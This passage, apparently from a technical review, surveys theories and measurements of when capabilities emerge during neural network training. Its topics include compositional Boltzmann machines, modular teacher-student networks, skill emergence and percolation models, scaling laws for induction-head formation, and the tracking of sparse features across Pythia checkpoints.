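and the machine generates low-energy states most often. The field g_i makes pixel i more or less likely to be on. The function U determines the activation function of the hidden units, here a ReLU with an adjustable threshold.

Tubiana and Monasson trained a machine with 400 hidden units on handwritten digits. Each hidden unit typically came to represent a small stroke. A generated digit combined about 20 strongly active units, while about 240 were silent. This representation is sparse, and it is also compositional because different combinations of strokes produced variants of digits that were missing from the training set. During training, the share of non-negligible weights fell to about 0.1, although the training procedure did not require sparse weights.

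To explain this, they used the replica method to analyse machines with random weights, of which a fraction p are nonzero. The calculation gives three phases. In the ferromagnetic phase, a single hidden unit dominates, so each unit acts as a template for a whole image. In the spin-glass phase, all hidden units are weakly active without any coherent pattern. In the compositional phase, many hidden units, but far from all, are strongly active.

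The compositional phase requires sparse weights, little randomness in the visible units, fields of intermediate strength and a high enough threshold. The threshold silences hidden units whose strokes are absent, much as a negative bias filters out crosstalk in the toy models of superposition. When p is small, the number of strongly active units is

L = ℓ*/p

where ℓ* comes from minimising the energy. Halving the share of nonzero weights should therefore double the number of strokes per image.

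Machines trained with different penalties on their weights followed this relation. The theory predicted the strength of the active units less well until Tubiana and Monasson added the uneven distribution of nonzero weights measured in trained machines, so this second comparison relies on a fit. In both comparisons, p comes from the trained machine, so the theory predicts how many parts combine once the weights are sparse, but not at what point training makes them sparse. In *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019) found the same phase in models of simplified proteins when the hidden layer was a suitable size and the features were sparse enough.

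### Recovering a teacher's modules

A network may combine familiar parts and still fail on combinations withheld from training. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, derived conditions for success using a teacher that performs many tasks. The teacher has M modules, each a full set of first-layer weights Θ_m, and a task mixes a few of them:

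W = z_1 Θ_1 + … + z_M Θ_M

The student has the same design as the teacher. It sees inputs and outputs for each task but not the coefficients z_m, so it has to infer its own coefficients. Schug and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly can also fit every other mixture if three main conditions hold. Every module has to occur in at least one training task. The tasks have to connect all the modules, so that no group of modules appears only apart from the rest. The student also needs the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher.

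To see why the second condition matters, suppose a task family has six modules and training covers the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. Training includes every module, yet the student will probably fail on the pair 1–6. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so the student may store modules 1 to 3 with the hidden units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with them in another. Each group works on its own, but adding module 1 to module 6 combines weights that belong to different hidden units. Training on the pair 3–4 as well forces a common order. With infinite data for each task, three random mixtures of each of these five pairs are almost certainly enough for the student to handle all mixtures of the six modules.

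In simulations, students recovered the teacher's modules well when the tasks were connected and less well when they were not. The third condition was less strict. A student slightly larger than the teacher learned better than one of the same size, because training reached a low loss more easily. When tasks switched modules on or off, recovery worsened once the student had more than about eight times the teacher's hidden units or twice its modules, but extra size did no harm when the coefficients varied continuously.

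Recovery here means that the student's modules are linear combinations of the teacher's, so a single student module need not correspond to a single teacher module. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit, and Schug and colleagues cannot guarantee that gradient descent will find one. The theorem predicts which sets of training tasks allow modules to be reused, but not when the modules form.

In the same experiments, two standard methods without built-in modules failed on withheld combinations. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* shows that standard networks can handle new combinations without such modules once the data and the network are large enough, provided that the training tasks cover the range of possible tasks well. When the networks succeeded, a linear decoder could read the components of a task from the hidden activations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*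 (2026) extends the theory to language models and gives sufficient conditions for recovering reusable reasoning skills from examples.

### Forecasting skills from their frequency

Theories that also predict timing need a simpler relation between the parts. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024), a network learns several sparse parity tasks, or skills. Each input indicates a skill and contains 32 other bits, three of which determine the answer for that skill. Skill k occurs with frequency f_k proportional to k^(−(α+1)), so higher-numbered skills are rarer.

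The theory replaces the network with a sum of ready-made skill functions, each multiplied by two trainable weights. As in a two-layer linear network, the product of the two weights follows an S-shaped curve. If r_k is the strength of skill k as a fraction of its final value, then

r_k = 1/(1 + (1/r_0 − 1) e^(−2ηB²S f_k T))

where r_0 is the starting strength, η the learning rate, S the size of the target output and T the number of steps. The frequency f_k plays the role that a mode's singular value plays in a linear network.

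A real network has to discover each skill function first, which takes longer. Nam and colleagues represented the delay by the constant B² and estimated it as 1/22 from a network trained on one skill. They estimated two further constants in the same way. A network needs about 800 examples of a skill to learn it, and about four hidden units to represent it. For five skills and α = 0.6, the theory then gives:

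| Skill | Share of examples | Time to emerge, relative to skill 1 | Training examples needed | Hidden units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 5% | 13.1 | 17,700 | 20 |

In two-layer networks trained on all five skills, each skill emerged at about the predicted time, amount of data and width. The predictions depend on a fit, but that fit used only one skill. The networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill because their hidden units learned at different speeds. Results for width varied a lot between runs because some networks used hidden units for a rare skill before a more frequent one. A transformer trained with α = 0.9 followed the predicted power law for the emergence times.

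The theory works because the skills do not interact. Each input calls for exactly one skill, and no skill is built from others. Nam and colleagues therefore forecast when separate skills appear, but their model does not cover reusing a part in a new combination.

### Inferring pairs that never occurred

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied new combinations of words using a transformer trained on an artificial language. The language has a grammar and restricts which words go together. For example, a telephone cannot walk. Its 900 entities and 18,000 properties fall into ten classes. The transformer produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps and matched verbs with their subjects and objects after about 1,000. It started to generalise about which descriptions fit which entities after about 10,000 steps.

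To predict this last transition, Lubana and colleagues treated the training data as a graph with a link between an entity and a property whenever the two occur together. If the data link "man" to both "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" to "walk", a path connects "lawyer" to "stoic". A learner that follows such paths can accept "stoic lawyer" without having seen it. With few links, the graph consists of small separate clusters. For E entities and K properties, a large connected cluster appears at about

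√(EK)

links, a transition known as percolation. Here that is about 4,000 links, out of 1.6 million possible pairs within classes. If each training step adds new links at a steady rate, the transition should occur at a step proportional to √K.

The onset of generalisation scaled as √K, where K is the number of properties, on two measures of whether descriptions fit. Quadrupling the properties therefore doubled the waiting time. The exponent was derived from the graph rather than fitted, but the test covered only how the onset scales, not its absolute value. On a second task, unscrambling descriptive sentences, the onset scaled as K^1.5. The theory does not explain this exponent, which rose to almost 2 when the number of entities doubled. That task evidently requires more than learning the pairs.

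### Capabilities that prompts do not reveal

Experiments on image generators suggest another reason why abilities that combine several parts appear late. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on images of objects that varied in shape, colour and size, withholding some combinations. The models first learned the training combinations, then those that differed from the nearest training combination in one property, and finally the one that differed in two.

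Success on a combination requires every property to be right, so its accuracy is a product. If each of n abilities has probability p of being learned at any step, the probability of having all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

For p = 0.1, this exceeds one half after 7 steps for one ability, 26 for ten and 48 for a hundred. The formula reproduces the sudden rise, but nobody calculated p for the diffusion model, so it explains the result only after the fact. The formula also assumes equal rates, whereas in the experiment the model learned colour much more slowly than the other properties, which delayed the last combination. On photographs of faces, the order held only partly, because the model learned one withheld combination before the training combinations. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the unequal numbers of women and men in the data.

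In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) traced the order in which a model learns concepts to "concept signal", which measures how much an image changes when one concept changes. A stronger contrast between red and blue made the model learn colour sooner, and a larger difference in size made it learn size sooner. Concept signal can be measured before training, so it predicts which of two concepts a model will learn first on a new dataset, though not how many steps this will take. They also reproduced the path of learning with an S-shaped curve, but they chose its shape to match what they had observed.

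They also found that the model could produce a withheld combination before it did so from prompts alone. The model had been trained on large red, large blue and small red circles. When prompted for a small blue circle, it at first drew something close to one of the training combinations. Interventions on its internal representations could already make it produce the right image during this period, but prompts alone succeeded only later in training.

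Nam and colleagues, Lubana and colleagues, and Okawa and colleagues all used the networks' outputs to date when abilities emerged. Given this delay, the internal parts may have formed earlier than those dates, and none of the theories predicts how much earlier.

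## Induction heads in transformers

An induction head is a mechanism inside a transformer that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A B and later A again, the induction head raises the probability of B. It is an operation rather than a direction in activation space, but researchers can score any transformer for it and so directly measure when it forms. It appears suddenly early in training, so researchers can test predictions of when it will form in language models trained on ordinary text.

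### How attention finds a repeated pair

A transformer keeps one activation vector for each token in the text, and attention heads move information between these vectors. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. When it updates position i, it gives position j, which is either i itself or an earlier position, the weight

e^(q_i·k_j) / (e^(q_i·k_1) + … + e^(q_i·k_i))

where q_i is the query at position i and k_j is the key at position j. This function, called softmax, makes the weights positive and their sum 1. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to the vector at position i. Each layer has one or more heads.

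Suppose a text mentions "Marta Oblin" and returns to "Marta" a page later. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, breaks the circuit that predicts "Oblin" into four steps:

1. At "Oblin", a head in the first layer puts most of its weight on the position just before, using only information about position.
2. That head copies "Marta" into a spare part of the vector for "Oblin".
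3. At the second "Marta", a head in the second layer searches for positions whose spare part contains "Marta", and finds "Oblin".
4. That head copies "Oblin" to the current position, which makes it the likely next token.

The circuit needs two layers because "Oblin" and the second "Marta" have nothing in common until the first layer has run. "Induction head" usually refers to the second-layer head.

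Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads formed abruptly in their language models, during a short phase early in training. In the same phase, the models acquired most of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change in the weights. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. The evidence that large models also depend on the heads for it was weaker.

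### A law for the time of emergence

Olsson's group found the transition after 1 to 3 billion training tokens, while a later study found it after 64 million to 2 billion. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) explain much of this spread by two training settings, the batch size B (the number of text sequences in each weight update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence).

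They trained GPT-2-type models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. With the smallest model, they varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens at a batch size of 16, and the batch size from 4 to 512 at a context length of 1,024 tokens. They also analysed six already trained models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from Pythia, a public family with saved checkpoints.

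Aoyama and colleagues detected induction heads with the prefix-matching score. They gave the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measured the attention weight a head put on the token that followed it in the first copy. The head's score is the average of these weights, and a perfect induction head scores 1. They took the best head's score at each checkpoint, fitted three straight segments to the curve (flat, rising, levelling off) and defined emergence as the point where the first segment meets the second.

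The number of updates before emergence is approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the numerator is about 574,000 and the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5 = 205, which gives U ≈ 2,800. Each update uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the head should appear after about 46 million tokens. For the Pythia models, which used a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, the law gives fewer updates, about 390, but more tokens, about 820 million. Both measured exponents in the denominator lie between 0, the value if only the number of updates mattered, and 1, the value if only the number of tokens mattered.

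### How well the law has been tested

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, which makes the law look more accurate than it is. Both counts are a number of updates multiplied by B × C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million, so much of the correlation comes from this shared factor. They also fitted the law to all 35 runs in which a head formed.

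Aoyama and colleagues tested the law on held-out runs only through cross-validation. In each of five rounds, they fitted the law to 28 runs and predicted the remaining seven. The law explained 77% to 93% of the variance in the number of updates. The held-out runs were mostly similar to the fitted ones, since all six Pythia models share one batch size and one context size. In this report's terms, the law is a fitted prediction, and it has not yet been tested on settings outside the fitted range.

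They also repeated six configurations with two further random seeds. The seeds agreed closely with one another, so the averages show where the law itself is off:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the law | Observed updates, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
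| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The prediction error of 400 updates at B = 16 and C = 1,024 is smaller than the gap between saved checkpoints, which was about 610 updates at that stage. The error at a context of 2,048 is more serious. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced the observed number of updates by 11%, but the law predicts 35%. Quadrupling the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16% instead of the predicted 40%. Both effects seem to level off at the upper end of the range, and large language models are trained with bigger batches and longer contexts than these. In another set of runs, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that very long contexts may delay the formation of the induction head, and they suggest the law may hold only below some context size.

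Between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, model size had no detectable effect on the number of updates needed to form an induction head. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. A model a hundred times larger could therefore need 0.55 to 1.8 times as many updates. The law also omits the learning rate, which was the same in all the GPT-2 runs.

### When no head forms

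With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no induction head formed within the billion tokens of training. More than 95% of contexts this short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so an induction head would almost never help.

To find out how much repetition is enough for an induction head to form, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models, with a context of 64 tokens, on text generated from the word-pair statistics of real English. They controlled two properties of the text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability is the share of these repeats that are followed by the same token as before. Reliability mattered more. An induction head formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs.

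From these models they fitted a boundary at which the best head's score reaches one half:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, the required reliability is 0.37, and at 0.01 it is 0.89. We can measure both frequency and reliability in a corpus before training, so we could in principle use the boundary to predict whether a head will form. But the boundary does not carry over to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency at a context of 64 is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The required reliability at that frequency is about 0.30, but heads formed anyway. This may be because the artificial text spreads repetition evenly over all words, while names and technical terms probably account for a large share of the reliable repeats in real text.

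Induction heads required more than repetition. In fully synthetic text where each token was drawn independently of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score even at the highest repetition rates, although other measures showed some similar behaviour. Close to the boundary, a head formed only when word frequencies were as uneven as in natural language and the words fell into groups with similar neighbours.

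### Why the head appears suddenly

Reddy's explanation comes from a two-layer attention network trained on a smaller task. The network receives eight items, each followed by its label, and then has to label a ninth item that matches one of the eight. There are 32 possible labels. Accuracy first rises slowly from 1/32 to 1/8 as the network learns to guess one of the eight labels in the context. It then jumps to nearly 100% when the induction head forms. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same sequence in a similar task, where the network first chooses randomly between the labels in the context, and then the loss drops suddenly as induction circuits form.

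Reddy reduced the process to three numbers. The strength of the first layer's attention to the previous token is a_1, the strength of the second layer's match is a_2, and a_3 measures how well the final classifier reads the label it receives. With N item-label pairs, the second layer gives the correct label the weight

e^y / (e^y + 2N), with y = a_2 e^(a_1) / (e^(a_1) + N)

The transition is steep because one softmax is nested inside another. For N = 8 and a_2 = 10, the correct label gets 16% of the weight at a_1 = 0, 44% at a_1 = 1 and 88% at a_1 = 2.

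All three numbers start at zero. The gradient for a_2 is proportional to a_3, and the gradient for a_1 is proportional to the product of a_2 and a_3, so at first only the classifier can learn. With L possible labels, the initial slope for a_3 is

(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

or 0.044 for 32 labels and eight pairs. As a_3 grows, it lets a_2 grow, and then a_1. If all the labels appear in every context (L = N), the slope is zero and guessing among them brings no benefit. In that case only two of six runs found the solution. Reddy then confirmed in the full network that learning is reliable when L is larger than N but not when they are equal.

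The model thus explains the order of the steps and gives a condition under which the head may fail to form, but it does not explain the measured exponents. It has no batch size. Its initial slope is about 1/(2N + 1) when L is large, so a longer context should slow learning, but in the language models a longer context made the head appear after fewer updates.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a similar reduction from the training equations. Their simplified two-layer transformer has 28D² weights for vectors of length D, or about 115,000 when D = 64. They proved that only 19 combinations of weights ever change if the weights start at zero, the data have no preferred directions, and each step averages over all possible data. In experiments, three of these combinations became large, and together they form an induction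 head. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, the head emerged in almost the same way but slightly earlier. For this reduced system, they proved that the three emerge in a fixed order and that the total time this takes grows as the square of the context length. Again, the predicted dependence on context length has the opposite sign to the measured one.

### How long the plateau lasts

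Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, calculated the waiting time for a still simpler task. The input is a sequence of C random vectors with d entries each, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last one. The model has to learn both this function and the fact that only the last position matters. Let w be its progress on the function and s the extra attention score of the last position. Near the start of training,

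dw/dt = (1 + s)/(√d C)

ds/dt = w/(√d C)

Both w and s begin at zero. At first only w grows, and it grows slowly because the relevant position gets just 1/C of the attention. As w grows, s increases, which makes w grow faster. The equations depend on time only through t/(√d C), so the plateau lasts for a time proportional to √d C, apart from a logarithmic factor. Simulations of the model gave exponents of 0.99 for C and 0.49 for d, close to the derived values of 1 and 0.5.

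The exponents changed in more realistic networks. A standard two-layer transformer trained with Adam on a version of this task had exponents of 0.80 for C and 1.29 for d. Zucchet and colleagues also tested associative recall, a task that requires an induction head. The network sees a list of pairs and has to complete one of them. The time to emergence grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. They suggest that the exponent for the number of pairs is so large because two attention layers must become selective together, each adding to it. The quadratic law of Muşat and colleagues supports this. But the exponents for real transformers are fitted, and only the general trend comes from the theory.

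The conflict with language models probably arises because the tasks differ. In associative recall, a longer list adds distractors, but each sequence still provides only one training answer. In language modelling, every position is a training example, so a longer context gives more examples per update and also contains more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues propose that these two benefits outweigh the harder search until the benefits level off. Their proposal would explain the sign of the context exponent, but nobody has derived the value 0.62 from it.

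Repetition also has different effects in synthetic tasks and natural text. In the solvable model, showing the relevant token r times in a sequence shortens the plateau by a factor of r, and in associative recall, repetition made emergence up to four times faster. When Aoyama and colleagues selected natural text with more repeated pairs, the score rose faster and higher, but it did not start rising significantly earlier.

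### Position, meaning and linear attention

The first half of the induction circuit uses position and the second half uses content. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning*, calculated which of the two a single attention layer should learn. In their model, a teacher mixes two tokens partly by position and partly by content, and the student has one trainable weight vector. The order parameters are this vector's overlaps with the teacher's content direction and with the position code. The lowest-loss solution uses position when the ratio of training examples to dimensions is below a critical value, and content when it is above. The critical value is higher when the teacher relies more on position.

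Experiments in 1,000 dimensions agreed well with these calculations, but training started near the solution being tested, in one case at the teacher's own weights. Gradient descent from random weights could reach either solution or get stuck elsewhere. This threshold, like those for specialisation, is an amount of data and not a training step, so the theory of Cui and colleagues gives no exponents to compare with the measured ones.

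Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) do follow training through time in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. They removed the softmax and trained one attention layer to perform linear regression on examples given in its input. This model is equivalent to a linear network whose inputs are products of three entries of the sequence, so the methods for deep linear networks apply. If the query and key weights form a single matrix, the loss drops suddenly, once. If the weights are separate and each head has a single query-key pair, the loss falls in steps, one for each principal direction of the inputs. The time to learn a direction from small starting weights is proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the variance along it. For variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the times are in the ratio 1 : 1.8 : 4 : 16.

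These are advance predictions, and the calculated curves closely match simulations. But the mechanism is regression, not copying, and context length hardly affects its timing. In the case Zhang and colleagues solved completely, the growth rate does not contain the context length, which enters only through a correction that shrinks as the context gets longer.

Two 2026 papers extend this kind of analysis. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the training dynamics of a single linear attention head on a finite set of examples, so they could track memorisation as well as generalisation. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) treats training as a series of escapes from saddle points. In the first stage, the query and key weights stay close to zero while the other weights align with a pattern determined by the data. Reddy and Zucchet et al. also found that attention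 can develop only after the weights that use its output.

The table compares how the number of updates depends on context and batch size:

| Source | Longer context | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues, measured in language models | Fewer updates, C^(−0.62) | Fewer updates, B^(−0.37) |
| Reddy | Slower start | Not in the model |
| Muşat and colleagues | More updates, C² | Not in the model |
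| Zucchet and colleagues, solvable model | More updates, about C | Not in the model |
| Cui and colleagues | No prediction of time | No prediction of time |
| Zhang and colleagues | Almost no effect | Not in the model |

None of the derivations can produce the batch exponent, because they average over the data or use the whole training set at every step. A theory of the measured law would need to include small-batch noise and how repeated pairs are distributed in real text.

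### The head and the ability credited to it

Even the ability to copy appears later than the induction head. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a second law to how accurately a model repeats a random sequence. Under this law, for B = 16 and C = 1,024, accuracy starts to improve at about 9,200 updates, roughly three times as many as the head takes to emerge. Accuracy counts only the model's top choice, which probably explains part of the delay.

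Other kinds of in-context learning may depend on different heads. A few-shot prompt gives a model several solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one. For example, a prompt might pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then name Peru. The answer, Lima, appears nowhere in the prompt, so a head that only copies earlier tokens cannot supply it. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), attribute few-shot learning mainly to function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task. In models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they found that function vector heads and induction heads are distinct but correlated.

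Induction heads remain essential on tasks closer to copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. The emergence law may therefore be a reasonable guide to when a model can start learning to continue repeated patterns. It does not predict when few-shot learning emerges, because Aoyama and colleagues did not measure function vector heads.

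## Sparse features across the checkpoints of language models

Researchers can test any checkpoint for an induction head because they know in advance what the head does. They have no such test for most features of a language model, so they use a sparse autoencoder or a related tool to find candidate features, then follow those through training. Most of these studies use the Pythia models, each of which was trained for 143,000 steps, with about 2.1 million tokens per step, and has 154 saved checkpoints.

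### One dictionary for many checkpoints

If researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, they have to work out afterwards which feature in one dictionary corresponds to which feature in the next. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. For a given token, let h_t be the activation vector at checkpoint t. The crosscoder turns the vectors from all T checkpoints into one list of coefficients z, then rebuilds each vector with that checkpoint's own decoder:

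z = σ(E_1 h_1 + … + E_T h_T + b)

h′_t = D_t z + c_t

The function σ sets weak coefficients to zero, and b and c_t are adjustable offsets. Feature i has one coefficient z_i for all checkpoints, but its direction, column i of D_t, can turn and change length from one checkpoint to the next. The sparsity penalty grows with z_i times the column's length, so the column shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help. If a column has length 0.02 at step 512 and 0.8 at step 2,000, the feature formed in between. As a check, Ge and colleagues fitted probes for individual features at each checkpoint. The probes' errors fell as the columns grew, with an average correlation of −0.87.

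### A turning point near step 1,000

Some features are present in the randomly initialised network, weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000, which is 0.7% of the way through training. Feature directions from before this point are almost at right angles to those from after it. Later the directions turn only gradually, and most features last to the end or close to it. Pythia has no saved checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so the change may start several hundred steps before step 1,000.

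The loss falls fastest before the turning point, when few new features exist. Ge and colleagues found that the model's predictions then approach the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and that the loss comes close to the lowest value achievable from those frequencies. This fits the theory of word embeddings, in which models learn the strongest co-occurrence statistics first. Almost every word has a nonzero coordinate on the leading modes of those statistics, so a sparse dictionary is poorly suited to finding them. The model may therefore be learning directions that the crosscoder misses.

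Later features emerge roughly in order from simple to complex. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token emerged mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a token pair repeats, emerged mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A second language model rated the complexity of 100 features from Pythia-160M, and its ratings correlated at 0.31 with when each feature peaked, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also reports that Pythia's features develop from detectors of particular tokens into detectors of abstract groups, and that this continues even after accuracy has stopped improving.

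Induction features appear in Pythia after at least 25 times as many training steps as the induction head, which the induction-head law puts at about 390 steps. This is probably because a head can copy tokens long before the middle layer has separate directions for the patterns being copied. Anyone who tests a theory of "when induction emerges" on Pythia therefore has to say whether they mean the head or the features.

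Some of these features affect the model's behaviour. Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature of Pythia-160M contributed to the choice of verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns emerged first, and features marking the end of the inserted phrase emerged later. Removing a few tens of the features that contributed most disrupted performance across checkpoints, while keeping only those features largely preserved it. The same held for two other simple tasks.

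Ge and colleagues also added up the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives, using the measure from the toy models of superposition. The total fell as the turning point approached and then rose to about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. They suggest that the network compresses its initial features to make room for new ones. The toy-model theories describe only the final arrangement of features, so they give no prediction of how the total changes during training.

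### What a fixed dictionary misses

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report that features emerge much later and more abruptly. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 units on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B, using 26,074 exam questions, and applied it unchanged to 24 earlier checkpoints. Only the strongest unit is active on each question. Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose, dropped by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, jumped by 56 points by step 40,000, and passed 99% at the last checkpoint. Concepts from physics and law were active from the first steps, while those from history and chemistry were inactive until about step 10,000.

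These dates mark when the activations begin to match the final dictionary, which may be long after a feature forms. The dictionary would barely detect a feature at step 5,000 if the feature's direction later turned by 60 degrees. The early activity on physics questions is also doubtful evidence of knowledge, because the strongest unit is active on every question by design, so some units are active even when the network's weights are random.

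Sawmya and colleagues found an even sharper threshold in model size. After they rotated each smaller model's activations to match those of the 12-billion-parameter model, fewer than 5% of concepts were active at 160 million parameters and about 95% at 410 million. Ge and colleagues found interpretable features in the 160-million-parameter model using a dictionary trained on that model, so a lack of features cannot explain its low score. The winner-takes-all rule may contribute to the jump. If one unit has a value of 1.00 and another has 0.98, a 3% rise in the second changes its status from absent to present.

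### Learning a feature and learning to express it

A language model scores each token v by the product h·w_v, where h is the last layer's activation vector and w_v is the token's row in the readout matrix. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that training changes the rows as well as h, so a new ability in the output may come from a change in either.

Suppose h is (3, 1) after a plural subject and (3, −1) after a singular one, and the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (0.1, 0). The model then scores "are" 0.3 higher than "is" in both cases, although a probe can recover the subject's number perfectly from the second coordinate. If the difference between the rows changes to (0, 1), the model scores the correct verb higher in both cases, with no change in h.

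By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could identify the subject's number almost perfectly, but the model still chose between the two verb forms at chance. Substituting the readouts of other intermediate checkpoints did not improve its choices. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay in Pythia-410M. A probe for the number of the upcoming verb improved fastest around step 300, while the model's grammatical choices improved fastest around step 1,400.

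To see when the readout develops, He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to its rows instead of to activations. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600. This window includes the turning point that Ge and colleagues found in the middle layers, and step 1,430, when Pythia's learning rate finishes its initial rise. Pythia models share a batch size, so comparing them cannot show whether the change depends on steps or on tokens. OLMo-2-7B, which was trained with a different recipe, reorganised most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, about 17 times as many steps into training but at a roughly similar fraction of the full run. However, the OLMo result was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

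He and colleagues then trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the step at which the typical readout feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. Halving the period over which the learning rate initially rises had no visible effect. The final losses differed by at most 0.06, so a setting that hardly affects a model's final loss can considerably change when its features peak.

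The equations for two-layer linear networks give the same factor of two. While a mode is weak, each layer's weight grows in proportion to the other's:

dp/dt = η_1 s q

dq/dt = η_2 s p

Both weights then grow at the rate s√(η_1η_2), so quadrupling one layer's learning rate doubles the growth rate and halves the waiting time. The agreement is suggestive but weak, because the saved checkpoints were spaced by factors of two, each setting had one run, and the equations assume plain gradient descent, which language models rarely use.

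### Does the gradient give advance notice?

Wang and colleagues looked for a sign of learning in the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. At each checkpoint, they fitted a probe for a concept and calculated what share of the squared gradient lay along the directions the probe used. Activations in Pythia-410M have 1,024 dimensions, so 15 random directions would contain about 1.5% of the squared gradient on average. If the 15 directions for parts of speech contain 6%, four times as much, their score is log₂ 4 = 2. The Concept Energy is this score minus the score of a control probe fitted to random labels.

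Across 19 checkpoints, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. The result depends on how the Concept Energy event is defined. The counts fall to 8 and 7 when the highest peak is used instead of the first, and to 4 for both models when the event is the step at which half of the total energy has accumulated.

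A linear network gives a similar order of events. For a mode of final strength s and current strength a, the squared gradient along its hidden direction is proportional to a(s − a)², which is largest at a = s/3. The mode grows fastest at a = s/2, so the gradient peaks first. But the lead is short. In the four-item example, the gradient for the distinction between animals and plants would peak at pass 195, and the mode would grow fastest at pass 215. Wang and colleagues treat two events as simultaneous unless their times differ by a factor of at least 1.4. If probe accuracy follows the mode's strength, the linear theory predicts that the two events would count as simultaneous, whereas most of their concepts showed a longer lead.

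The theory also predicts one peak per mode, but about 45% of the measured curves had several. Language models seem to return to some concepts after a probe can already detect them, which a theory with independent modes cannot explain.

### Stages in the loss landscape

Another measure needs no list of concepts. The local learning coefficient, which is low when many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, gave the order of arrangements in the toy model of superposition. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated it throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. At each checkpoint they sampled weights near the current ones, favouring those with low loss, and measured how far the average loss of the samples exceeded the current loss. A small excess means a low coefficient.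 They divided training at the points where the curve briefly levelled off and then looked for changes in the network:

| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions came to match the frequencies of token pairs |
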